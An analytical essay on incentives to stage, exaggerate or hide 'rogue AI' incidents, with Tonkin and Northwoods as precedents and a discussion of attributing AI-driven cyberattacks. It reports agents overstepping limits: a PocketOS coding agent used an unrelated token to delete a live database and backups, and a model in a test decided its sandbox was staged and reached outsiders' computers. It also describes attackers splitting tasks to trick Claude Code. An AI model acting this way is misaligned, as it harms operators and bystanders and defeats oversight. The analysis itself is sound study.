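A foreign state could gain if a false incident led its rival to shut down or disrupt its own AI industry. States already have hackers, who could use AI agents to carry out an attack and leave signs pointing to an American developer. Hugging Face's first investigation showed how hard it can be for a victim to identify who is running an automated attack. The developer's logs would contain no matching activity, which might expose the trick if people trusted the developer. The uncertain result may be a larger deterrent, because the attack could lead the rival government to merge its AI companies into a better-funded and better-guarded national project, and the rival might retaliate if it discovered who was responsible.

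Campaign groups are much less able to stage an incident, because they do not run frontier models and rarely see the logs. They can still gain attention, donations and new laws from a frightening event, and safety advocates had been warning for years about a "warning shot" of the kind Perrigo describes. People who have long expected an event may be quick to see it in ambiguous evidence. Opponents of AI regulation may be too quick to dismiss a real warning. Both groups need journalists and lawmakers to believe them, so they could lose most of their influence if one of their claims were proven false.

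Investors who have bet against an AI company's shares gain if an incident frightens the market, while shareholders may gain from silence or from a story that makes the company's models seem powerful. Few investors could stage an incident, but they can spread rumors about one. Laws against market manipulation deter some of this, and trading records can show who placed a bet shortly before a rumor appeared. An investor who spread a false rumor would want to move the share price and would have no particular interest in seizing control of AI, but officials might still act on the rumor.

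### Who gains from denying or shrinking a real incident

The developers that might profit from alarm also have strong reasons to hide or minimize what their agents do. Customers may leave, victims may sue and regulators may demand records. These pressures grow as companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that agentic AI raises significant and unpredictable legal risks, according to the Milwaukee Sun. Companies usually include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how Anthropic judges the danger, but it does show that incidents with agents could cost the company money.

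Calling an AI agent "rogue" can make an incident seem larger and the company seem less responsible for it. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes a legal reason to use the word. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, because the main statute applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer. A developer accused of hacking would therefore benefit if investigators accepted that its agent had acted alone. This gives a company a motive to exaggerate an agent's autonomy even while it plays down the damage.

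Ferguson rejects this way of talking. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reported that at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, he promised to keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. He said that in many cases where companies announced that agents had broken loose, audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it." His view makes a false claim of rogue AI harder to exploit. If an agent is a tool, the government's natural response is to penalize the company that used it carelessly, and it has less reason to treat the model as an escaped enemy the state must capture.

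His account does not fit every case. Nobody appears to have ordered the Hugging Face attack, for example. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups. The agent broke PocketOS's explicit safety rules, but the token let it delete live data and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation. Brinsa, a business consultant who largely shares Ferguson's outlook, concludes that an agent's access usually determines how much damage it can do, whatever its instructions say.

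Ferguson has interests of his own. He argues that the government should use existing laws before writing new ones, and consumer protection law, which his agency enforces, is easier to apply if agents are tools that companies control. But he also put responsibility on the people who directed the tool in 2024. Brinsa recounts that he objected that year when the FTC penalized Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law. His remarks in Austin were not a court ruling or a formal rule, and Brinsa notes that liability in a real case would depend on the facts.

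Hiding an incident is probably easier than inventing one, because an invented attack requires a public claim that others can test, while a developer can hide a real attack by keeping quiet about records that few outsiders can see. The evidence that came to light in 2026 fits this pattern. It includes several late or incomplete disclosures and no known staged incident, though the most successful cases of hiding or staging would still be secret.

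### A simple model of when faking pays

The following model shows how these incentives and restraints might combine. It is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that faking an incident brings a gain of B if it works and a penalty of C if someone exposes it in time. Let d be the probability of exposure before the faker's power is secure. The expected gain is then (1 − d)B and the expected penalty is dC, so faking pays if

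(1 − d)B > dC, which is the same as d < B / (B + C).

If B is 10 and C is 40, faking is worthwhile on average only when d is below 10/50, or 0.2. At a 10 percent risk of exposure, the faker has an expected gain of 5 (9 minus 4), but at 30 percent this becomes an expected loss of 5 (12 minus 7).

Exposing a staged or inflated incident matters only if it happens before those responsible have secured power. A government that has already taken over the courts and the press may suffer no penalty when the truth comes out. An investigation that is certain to find the truth after two years would do little to deter someone who can secure power in six months.

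Staging an attack is risky partly because accomplices may reveal it. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has an independent 5 percent chance of revealing it in time. With four people, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, just under the limit of 20 percent. With five, it is about 23 percent, and the plan is no longer worth the risk. Real conspirators do not act independently, since one confession can prompt others and a shared threat can keep everyone silent, but the risk generally grows with the number of people who know.

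Exaggerating an incident usually takes fewer accomplices than staging one because the event has already happened. The penalty is also likely to be smaller. Staging a cyberattack involves serious crimes and leaves technical traces, while someone who overstates a real attack can blame early confusion or rely on a vague term such as "loss of control". Critics then have to prove what that person knew at the time. The table assumes that exaggeration brings half the gain of staging.

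| | Gain (B) | Penalty (C) | Chance of exposure in time (d) | Faking pays if d is below | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging an incident | 10 | 40 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −5 |
| Exaggerating a real one | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +3 |

With these numbers, a calculating actor would exaggerate an incident rather than stage one. Different numbers could reverse this, but the reasons to expect lower penalties and less exposure from exaggerating apply to most of the actors discussed above.

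Advanced AI could weaken deterrence by increasing the gain from staging an incident and reducing the number of accomplices needed. If B rose from 10 to 160 while C stayed at 40, staging would be worthwhile at any risk of exposure below 0.8. Forethought points out that AI systems could do secret work, such as developing weapons, without human workers who might become whistleblowers. The same would apply to a staged cyberattack. Harsher penalties can offset only part of this, because a penalty has a practical maximum and does little to deter a leader who expects to escape it.

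The model probably makes staging look more attractive than it is. In it, a fake always succeeds unless someone exposes it, but the public might not believe the story, or the law might not provide the power the faker wanted. If an unexposed fake had only an even chance of working, the limit in the first example would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11. The model also leaves out the option of waiting. Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if a clear chance arose. If real incidents remain as common as they were in 2026, an opportunist would have little need to stage one.

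## Gulf of Tonkin and Operation Northwoods as precedents

Two declassified American cases from the 1960s bear on how officials might handle a doubtful or invented AI incident. In August 1964, after a reported naval attack that almost certainly never took place, President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam and Congress gave him broad authority to use force. Two years earlier, the most senior US military officers had proposed faking Cuban attacks to justify invading Cuba, but nobody carried out the plan.

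### The first clash in the Gulf of Tonkin

In the summer of 1964, the US military was running two separate operations off the coast of North Vietnam. Navy destroyers patrolled the Gulf of Tonkin to intercept radio messages and radar signals, while South Vietnamese commandos with American training and supplies raided coastal targets. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, President Johnson had approved the raids in January.

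The fullest account of the signals evidence is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Hanyok writes that commandos attacked the island of Hon Me on the night of July 30. The destroyer Maddox was patrolling nearby, and on the afternoon of August 2 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats chased it. The Maddox fired three warning rounds before the boats opened fire, although the Johnson administration insisted that the North Vietnamese had fired first. The destroyer's guns and jets from an aircraft carrier then damaged all three boats. Four sailors died on one of them, and the Maddox took a single bullet hole.

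There is "no doubting" that this attack happened (U.S. Naval Institute, 2008). Johnson played it down. Intercepted messages included an order from naval headquarters in Haiphong not to fight by day, so officials in Washington suspected that a local commander had acted on impulse. Johnson sent a protest note and announced that the patrols would continue with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy.

The official account called the attack unprovoked, which was misleading given the raids. Part of the patrol's purpose was to prompt North Vietnamese reactions that American listening posts could record. But the clash does not look like an incident that somebody provoked as a pretext. Hanyok found that Washington had never considered that Hanoi might connect the destroyer with the raids, and Johnson made little use of the clash.

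### The reported second attack

At 6:15 p.m. local time on August 4, a US Marine listening post in South Vietnam sent an urgent warning that North Vietnam might attack the destroyers that night. The warning was based on an intercepted message that named no target. Analysts at a Navy post in the Philippines read the same message as an order to refuel one of the boats damaged on August 2. They gave their report a lower priority, and it came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, believed that American intelligence had intercepted a plan to attack him. He did not know that the warning was only an interpretation.

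Radar contacts began to appear after 8 p.m., and the destroyers opened fire at about 9:40. Over the next two hours the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the crews believed they were dodging over two dozen torpedoes. Most of the radar contacts vanished after only a few sweeps. Sonar operators reported torpedo noises whenever the ships turned sharply, and Herrick and his officers eventually realized that the rudders were reflecting the sound of the ships' own propellers. Pilots flew to the positions the radar indicated and found nothing. One of them, James Stockdale, later said that "there were no boats", a remark that opens the chapter on the crisis in NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*.

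Herrick soon reported that the action left "many doubts", except for an apparent attempt at an ambush at the start. He suggested a thorough search from the air for wreckage in the morning. Washington did not wait for one. Hanyok's sources give this sequence for August 4, in Washington time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | The Pentagon learns that the destroyers are reporting an attack. |
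| About 1 p.m. | Herrick sends his doubts. |
| By 2:00 p.m. | Johnson has approved air strikes. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, calling from the Pacific, tells the Pentagon that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes appear doubtful. |
| 2:33 p.m. | NSA issues a translation that looks like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. |
| Shortly before 5 p.m. | Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff meet and conclude that the attack was real. |
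| About 10:30 p.m. | The strike aircraft take off. |

McNamara and the chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence, two of which came from the NSA translation. According to the translation, the North Vietnamese claimed to have shot down two planes and admitted that they had "sacrificed two ships". Johnson had approved the strikes before the translation arrived, so it mainly helped officials set aside their doubts.

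The translation was badly wrong. The Navy post in the Philippines had translated the key phrase as "two comrades", which probably referred to men killed or wounded on August 2. Hanyok concluded that somebody at NSA had probably joined two separate messages into one. The first message must have been written at about the time the destroyers opened fire, too early to describe how a battle had ended. The original Vietnamese text is missing from NSA's archive, so nobody can establish why the translation said "ships" instead of "comrades".

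Both houses of Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on August 7, with only two senators opposed. According to AP's *US govt skewed intelligence to enter Vietnam War* (2005), the resolution empowered Johnson to take "all necessary steps" in the region and opened the way for a large-scale commitment of US forces. William Bundy, a State Department official, had drafted a similar resolution in June, but Johnson shelved it because he feared it would spoil his moderate image before the November election.

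The June draft shows that the administration wanted this authority before it had an incident to justify it, but not that Johnson knew the attack was imaginary when he ordered the strikes. He apparently came to doubt it within days, when he remarked that the sailors "were just shooting at flying fish", but he did not correct the public account.

### From honest error to distortion

The first mistakes seem to have been honest. A team of perhaps fewer than ten people at NSA handled the crisis in shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists were barely out of language school. The team was unsure whether the message about the planes referred to that night or to August 2, and linked it to the new battle because the times coincided. Hanyok calls this an analytic "coin toss".

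NSA then had several chances to correct the error. While the destroyers were opening fire, the Marine post reported that the boats in its original warning were to be towed for repairs. Nobody intercepted radio orders like those that had accompanied the August 2 attack, and nobody detected the North Vietnamese boats' radar during the supposed battle, although American listeners had picked it up on August 3 and earlier on August 4. On August 6, after McNamara had complained that the evidence was insufficient, NSA urgently asked the listening team aboard the Maddox for any intercept that proved an attack. The team replied within about five hours that it had none. Judging by the message times, the reply came in the early hours of August 7 in Washington, the day Congress voted. By then NSA had translated a North Vietnamese summary of the recent fighting, which covered August 2 and August 5 but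 mentioned no battle on August 4.

NSA's reports nevertheless became more confident. A summary on August 6 declared that intercepts showed "irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had engaged in planned combat. Analysts supported this claim with fragments taken out of context. One stated that a naval officer named Khoai "had met the enemy", but the original message, sent after the supposed battle, was about what a boat should do when it met the enemy in future.

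In October, NSA compiled a chronology that became its standard account. Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports and translations relevant to August 4, but the chronology used only six, all of which could suggest hostile intent. It went to only ten recipients. When Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, NSA gave them only material from the chronology. The agency had selected that material in its own defense, and the committees had no way to know what was missing.

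Hanyok considers this selection deliberate, but he rejects a conspiracy with manufactured evidence. He found no memo explaining the selection and no support for the claim that the White House had pressed analysts for a particular answer. He thinks the analysts believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it. History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* reproduces a press report in which two people familiar with his work say instead that NSA officers distorted the intelligence to cover up their mistakes. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, disputed some of Hanyok's statements but said he had made a more convincing case that there was no second attack. Hanyok (2006) defended his article in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*.

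A few people still argue that North Vietnam attacked. An article in the naval magazine Proceedings (2010) cites two pilots who saw gun flashes on the water, and other witnesses who saw lights they believed came from one or more small, fast boats. Their testimony deserves some weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the lack of any North Vietnamese radio traffic or radar emissions from a battle, or with Hanyok's finding that the boats would have had to travel far faster than their top speed to reach the destroyers.

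Six weeks later, on September 18, two other American destroyers again fired at radar contacts in the gulf, using almost 300 rounds, and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for debris while the military prepared another strike. The searchers found no wreckage or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. The search was not necessarily what restrained him, since he already had his resolution and may have had less need of an incident. But it cast serious doubt on the report within a day or two.

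### The Northwoods proposals

Operation Northwoods came out of a covert campaign to overthrow Fidel Castro's government in Cuba. An invasion by CIA-backed Cuban exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. That November, President John F. Kennedy set up a new program, Operation Mongoose, run by Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer at the Pentagon. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told Lansdale's staff in February 1962 that the Cuba operation was now the country's highest priority.

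On March 5, 1962, Lansdale's office asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to describe pretexts that would justify a US invasion of Cuba. Their reply, *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), went to the defense secretary on March 13, signed by their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer. The chiefs suggested provoking Cuba into a real clash. They also listed attacks that the United States could stage or simulate and blame on Cuba. Some involved only invented victims, but others could have injured or killed real people. The chiefs wanted the incidents to build up gradually among seemingly unrelated events to hide their purpose and make Cuba look reckless.

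The paper was a serious proposal, not an order. The chiefs called it a "preliminary submission suitable for planning purposes" and expected other agencies to send similar ideas, some of which they understood the State Department was already preparing. Leaders could then consider each project separately. The chiefs asked to control the military side of the plan, and they recommended keeping the paper from regional US commanders and from American officers assigned to NATO. They wanted projects ready within a few months, while they could still be reasonably certain that an invasion would not directly involve the Soviet Union.

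Kennedy met the officials in charge of Mongoose on March 16. *The Lansdale Memo Re* (Lansdale, 1962) records that Lemnitzer mentioned military plans for "creating plausible pretexts to use force". Kennedy replied bluntly that they were not discussing the use of US military force. He added that the four divisions Lemnitzer had in mind for Cuba might be needed in Berlin or elsewhere.

Kennedy's refusal in this exchange, often cited as the moment when civilian leaders rejected Northwoods, was narrow. Lansdale recorded no decision on the memorandum and no objection from Kennedy to deceiving the public, and he did not note whether Kennedy had read it. Kennedy gave a military reason, and a president who wanted an invasion that spring might have answered differently. Kennedy continued to support other covert action, and in August he approved a larger program of infiltration and sabotage. The request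 for pretexts had come from a program that Kennedy had created, so the generals were not acting entirely on their own initiative.

Even so, the plan needed approval from above and never got it. The chiefs had written that any pretext would first lead to "a political decision", which left the president free to refuse. Northwoods is strong evidence that senior officials in a democracy can write such a plan and send it up the chain of command, but weaker evidence that their superiors will reliably refuse, because one president's refusal is little indication of what the next would do.

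### How the two cases differ, and how long the truth took

In the Gulf of Tonkin, officials acted after a real clash and a false alarm, before they had checked the evidence, and analysts later protected the mistake without anyone needing to plan a deception. Operation Northwoods was a plan to fabricate incidents, but it was never carried out. An investigator looking for plotters might have found the Northwoods planners, but could have cleared everyone involved in the Tonkin reports of plotting without correcting the false story.

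| | Gulf of Tonkin | Operation Northwoods |
|---|---|---|
| Event | False report of an attack on August 4, 1964 | Proposal of March 13, 1962 |
| Government action | Air strikes the same day in Washington; resolution after three days | None |
| Release of the main record | November 30, 2005 | 1997 |
| Delay | 41 years | 35 years |

The public learned of problems with the official account of Tonkin well before the 41 years had passed. Within a few years, magazine articles pointed out contradictions between the crews' accounts. Senate hearings in 1968 left many senators skeptical, and a critical book followed in 1969. The signals evidence took much longer to become public. Hanyok published his study inside NSA in early 2001. History News Network recounts that the researcher Matthew Aid requested it in April 2004 and went to the New York Times after learning that senior NSA officials were trying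 to block its release. The newspaper reported that officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence behind the Iraq war. NSA's *Gulf of Tonkin* page dates the first release to November 30, 2005, and the second to May 30, 2006. Congress had repealed the resolution more than thirty years before these releases, and the war was long over.

The Northwoods file became public with government records connected to Kennedy's assassination. A record form in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Northwoods* (1962) file lists 197 pages, last reviewed in October 1997 and released with deletions. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Operation Northwoods* notes that researchers have located only one copy, although several must once have existed. If officials had destroyed that copy too, little evidence of the proposals might remain beyond Lemnitzer's brief remark to Kennedy.

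### How well the comparison fits AI

The closest parallel with AI is that very few people can read the evidence. In 1964, officials relied on English summaries of intercepted Vietnamese messages. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside researchers who studied OpenAI's transcripts left much of the analysis to AI agents. A president or minister would see only a summary, and a small change in wording could matter as much as the change from "comrades" to "ships". If an agent copied some files to an outside server and a hurried analyst wrote that the model had copied itself, officials would think they were facing a system that its developer could no longer switch off.

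A real first event can also make a false second one believable. Herrick's crews expected an attack on August 4 because they had read of one and because the Maddox had survived one two days before. The 2026 incidents could have the same effect, since anyone who now reports that an agent has broken out of a test can point to a confirmed case, and listeners may ask for less proof than they would have a year earlier. This could help an honest witness as much as a liar, and could also lead engineers to mistake a software fault for an escape.

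The political reaction has been similarly fast, but so far its consequences have been smaller. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but introducing a bill is a much smaller step than passing one. Johnson had a draft resolution ready before the Tonkin incident. Officials who already have an AI bill or order prepared could likewise act before anyone has checked the facts, and some emergency powers would not require a new vote.

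The biggest difference is who owns the evidence. In 1964 the US government owned the destroyers, the listening posts and the archive, so nobody outside it could contradict the NSA's account with American records. If officials exaggerated an AI incident, the developer could publish evidence against them from its own systems, much as Anthropic disputed the government's claim about Fable 5. This protection is weaker if the company benefits from the exaggeration or depends on government contracts. After a takeover, the government would hold the evidence, as it did in 1964.

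Private ownership also removes a restraint that applied to Northwoods. The Joint Chiefs had to ask civilian leaders for permission. A company executive who wanted to stage or provoke an incident might need only a few engineers and might have no superior who could refuse.

Outside victims provide another check that was missing in 1964. The only outsider with records of August 4 was North Vietnam, and officials in Washington would have given little weight to an enemy's denials. Hugging Face had its own records of the July 2026 attack and could publish an account without OpenAI's help. But an incident confined to a developer's own machines may have no outside victim.

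Digital records are also much easier to copy than the papers in these cases. A developer could send its logs to several outside organizations within minutes, so losing one copy would matter less than losing the Vietnamese text did. The developer would have to send the copies before it lost control of its systems, and secrecy rules or court orders could prevent this. Copying also does not show that the original was genuine, which is the problem tamper-evident logs are meant to solve.

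## What a claim of rogue AI has to prove

An official who wants power over an AI company because its model has "gone rogue" is usually claiming that a harmful event happened, that an AI system carried it out, that no person directed it, that the danger continues, and that the proposed measure would stop it. Each of these five claims needs its own evidence, and different people tend to hold the evidence for each.

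| Proposition | Evidence that would support it | Who normally holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The event happened. | Records of the intrusion or damage from the affected systems | The victim and its security contractors |
| An AI system carried it out. | Transcripts of the model's actions that match the victim's records | The developer, or whoever ran the model |
| No person directed it. | The model's full instructions, and records of who could step in while it ran | Whoever ran the model |
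| The danger continues. | Signs that the model is still running beyond its operator's control, or that stolen passwords still work | The operator, cloud companies and other possible victims |
| The measure would stop it. | An explanation of how the measure would work, preferably with a test | Engineers at the developer and in government, if anyone has done the work |

Strong evidence for one of these claims can make the others look proven too. In the Gulf of Tonkin, a real attack made the false report of a second attack two days later easier to believe.

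### How a true claim can lend credit to a false one

Even the claim that an attack took place can be wrong, because computer systems often fail without one. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, recalled a run of outages that autumn at Microsoft and at federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials blamed technical problems for most of them, but the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. Anyone who wanted to blame all the outages on hackers or an AI could have pointed to that one case.

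A victim's logs mostly record what reached its systems, so they may confirm a break-in without identifying who was behind it. Hugging Face, for example, could tell that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. But once a victim confirms a break-in, people may also accept the accuser's account of who did it.

Someone who claims that an AI went rogue has to prove both that it carried out the attack and that no person told it to. In some cases, people asked for only part of what the AI did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had to solve a hacking exercise. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model reasoned that publishing a software package on the real internet would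 be an attack, then decided that its surroundings were staged and published it. The package ran on fifteen real computers belonging to outsiders. People had asked the model to hack, but nobody had asked it to touch those computers. An accuser could leave out the первое request to hack, and the developer's critics could leave out that the request didn't cover those computers.

A claim of continuing danger is hard to disprove because an official can always say that a copy of the model may be running somewhere, and no developer can search every computer in the world. It is more reasonable to expect the accuser to produce some sign of the copy, such as network traffic or a new victim.

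Sometimes the danger continues and the obvious remedy fails. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free hacking tool built around AI agents, for testing computer defenses. Criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse. A count covering June to late November included 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. The count shows that the removal failed to stop the tool from spreading, but it does not measure attacks, since security researchers run some of the panels.

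Seizing an AI company would not remove copies of its model from outside computers, and if there are no such copies, the developer itself can usually switch the model off. A government might still argue that the developer refuses to act, or that finding the copies requires the developer's staff and compute. Those arguments are reasonable, but proving that the model escaped is not enough to support them. The government would also need evidence about the company's conduct or what the search requires.

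### Why attribution is hard

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an act. It is difficult here because people and AI agents break into computers in much the same ways. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means that human intruders also use routinely, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

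A person can also direct an attack without appearing in it. With a tool like ARTEX, the operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the necessary programs, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The victim sees only the steps, not whether the operator typed one sentence or is approving every move.

Investigators can look for signs of an AI agent. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs. Some programs also identify themselves. ARTEX, for example, may include its name in the label it sends to websites. But the FBI warns that attackers can alter these labels. It also advises defenders to check internet addresses against other evidence, because a cloud company may have reassigned an attacker's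 old address to a harmless customer.

The security firm Volexity faced this problem in October 2025, when it concluded that a hacking group was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity said that no single piece of data could prove this and relied instead on the combination of nonsensical decisions, the campaign's pace and the variety of attacks. That is reasonable evidence that the group used AI, but it gives little indication of how closely people supervised the AI.

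### False clues in the Olympic Destroyer attack

Attackers sometimes plant evidence against someone else. In February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published by the Russian security company Kaspersky, the attack shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Olympics website.

Kaspersky compared the malware with its collection of known samples. Security Affairs reports that one feature, the Rich header, gave a "100% match" with malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and matched nothing else in the collection. The Rich header is a record, inside a program file, of the tools used to build it.

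Kaspersky's researchers then examined an affected facility in South Korea and found other evidence that did not fit Lazarus, so they checked the header by hand. It did not match the code in the file. Someone had copied it from Lazarus malware on purpose. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* quoted the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk as saying that attribution was "getting impossible".

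Kamluk was too pessimistic about this case. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reported that prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed "false flag". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also blamed the GRU with high confidence, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. The indictment is only an accusation, but it fits Kaspersky's finding that the North Korean clue was fake.

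Researchers exposed the forgery within about a month, while the criminal charges took more than two and a half years. In the first few weeks, a government that wanted a reason to act against North Korea could have cited the perfect match, perhaps sincerely. Investigators of an alleged AI attack could make the same kind of comparison that exposed the forgery, for example by checking whether the developer's records show activity at the times the victim recorded. If the records don't match, someone may have planted the clues, or the attacker may have run a downloaded model on private machines, where the developer would have no records.

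### The dispute over Anthropic's 2025 espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organizations. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

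The attackers tricked Claude by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A genuine transcript of one such task might therefore look like authorized work, with no trace of the attackers' real purpose.

In its online summary, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". This could easily give the impression that Claude had gone rogue, though Anthropic did not claim that. The summary also said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

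The error matters because the full report treated the pace of the attack as proof that Claude acted autonomously. Several requests per second is too fast for a person at a keyboard, but an ordinary script can send requests at that rate without any AI. Anthropic had better evidence because it could see how the attackers used Claude, but it did not publish the prompts, so outsiders could not judge how much direction they contained.

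Critics focused on the missing evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that intrusion reports usually include indicators of compromise, such as the tools and computers the attackers used. Other organizations can search their own records for these signs. Anthropic published none, so readers could not check whether they were victims or test the company's account against their own data.

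CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* collected several reactions. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), praised Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had intervened. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open-weight models, so it also had an interest in the argument. LeCun offered no evidence that Anthropic had invented anything.

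Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop that people had built the framework that ran the attacks, and that this was the hardest part of the system. He said the campaign was "not fully automatic", though he thought it would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The 80 to 90 percent figure covers tactical work during the attacks, so it seems to leave out much of the human work Klein considered hardest.

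Klein's reply addresses the complaint that Anthropic had left defenders without help better than it addresses the one about public proof. A company may have good reasons to keep indicators private, since publishing them can warn the attackers. But outsiders then have to trust either Anthropic or the firms that received the data.

The attribution to China has a similar weakness. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and a list of targets that suited China's intelligence service. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, though a careful impostor could copy that schedule. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the hackers wanted Anthropic to notice them. Klein said he had further evidence he could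 not disclose.

The dispute was still going on when Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security announced on November 26, less than two weeks after publication, that they were asking Anthropic to testify (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Their announcement called the campaign "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous", which was more careful than Anthropic's own summary. Axios reported that at the December hearing, Anthropic's Logan Graham asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing information about AI threats. Such channels would help defenders, but could also keep more of the evidence from the public.

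Anthropic's account was probably right in its main points. Anthropic never claimed that Claude had acted alone, so it did not need to show that. Someone who cited the report as evidence of an AI beyond human control would be using its credibility to support a claim that Anthropic had not made.

### Why AI-run attacks are now plausible

A year later, reports of attacks by AI agents were no longer surprising. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, wrote that the agency believed the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. The tools were cheap to run, and they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later versions might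 be stealthier.

The FBI then warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It named no victims or culprits. That week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, but gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

The Hacker News reports that the security firm CrowdStrike traced one October campaign to a Chinese group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations and planted malware at nine. Microsoft found that, in several attacks, another group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. In a November alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets.

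These attacks make it more believable that an AI carried out a given intrusion, but also more likely that a person was behind it. In the campaigns that The Hacker News describes, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work. An investigator who finds signs of an AI agent in late 2026 should first suspect that a person is using it.

The official vocabulary may lead the public to overestimate the AI involved in an attack. Skinner explains that the FBI calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order from the Trump administration directs agencies to use that term instead. A warning about "SI-enabled" attacks can therefore refer to someone running a free hacking program, but a listener who does not know about the order might imagine a machine smarter than any human.

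### Grading how serious an incident is

On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale of 0 to 5, an incident reaches level 2 when it moves from a test environment into real systems and several signs of trouble indicate the same kind of behavior. In August 2026, the institute rated the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at level 2 because agents in all of them had gained unauthorized access to resources.

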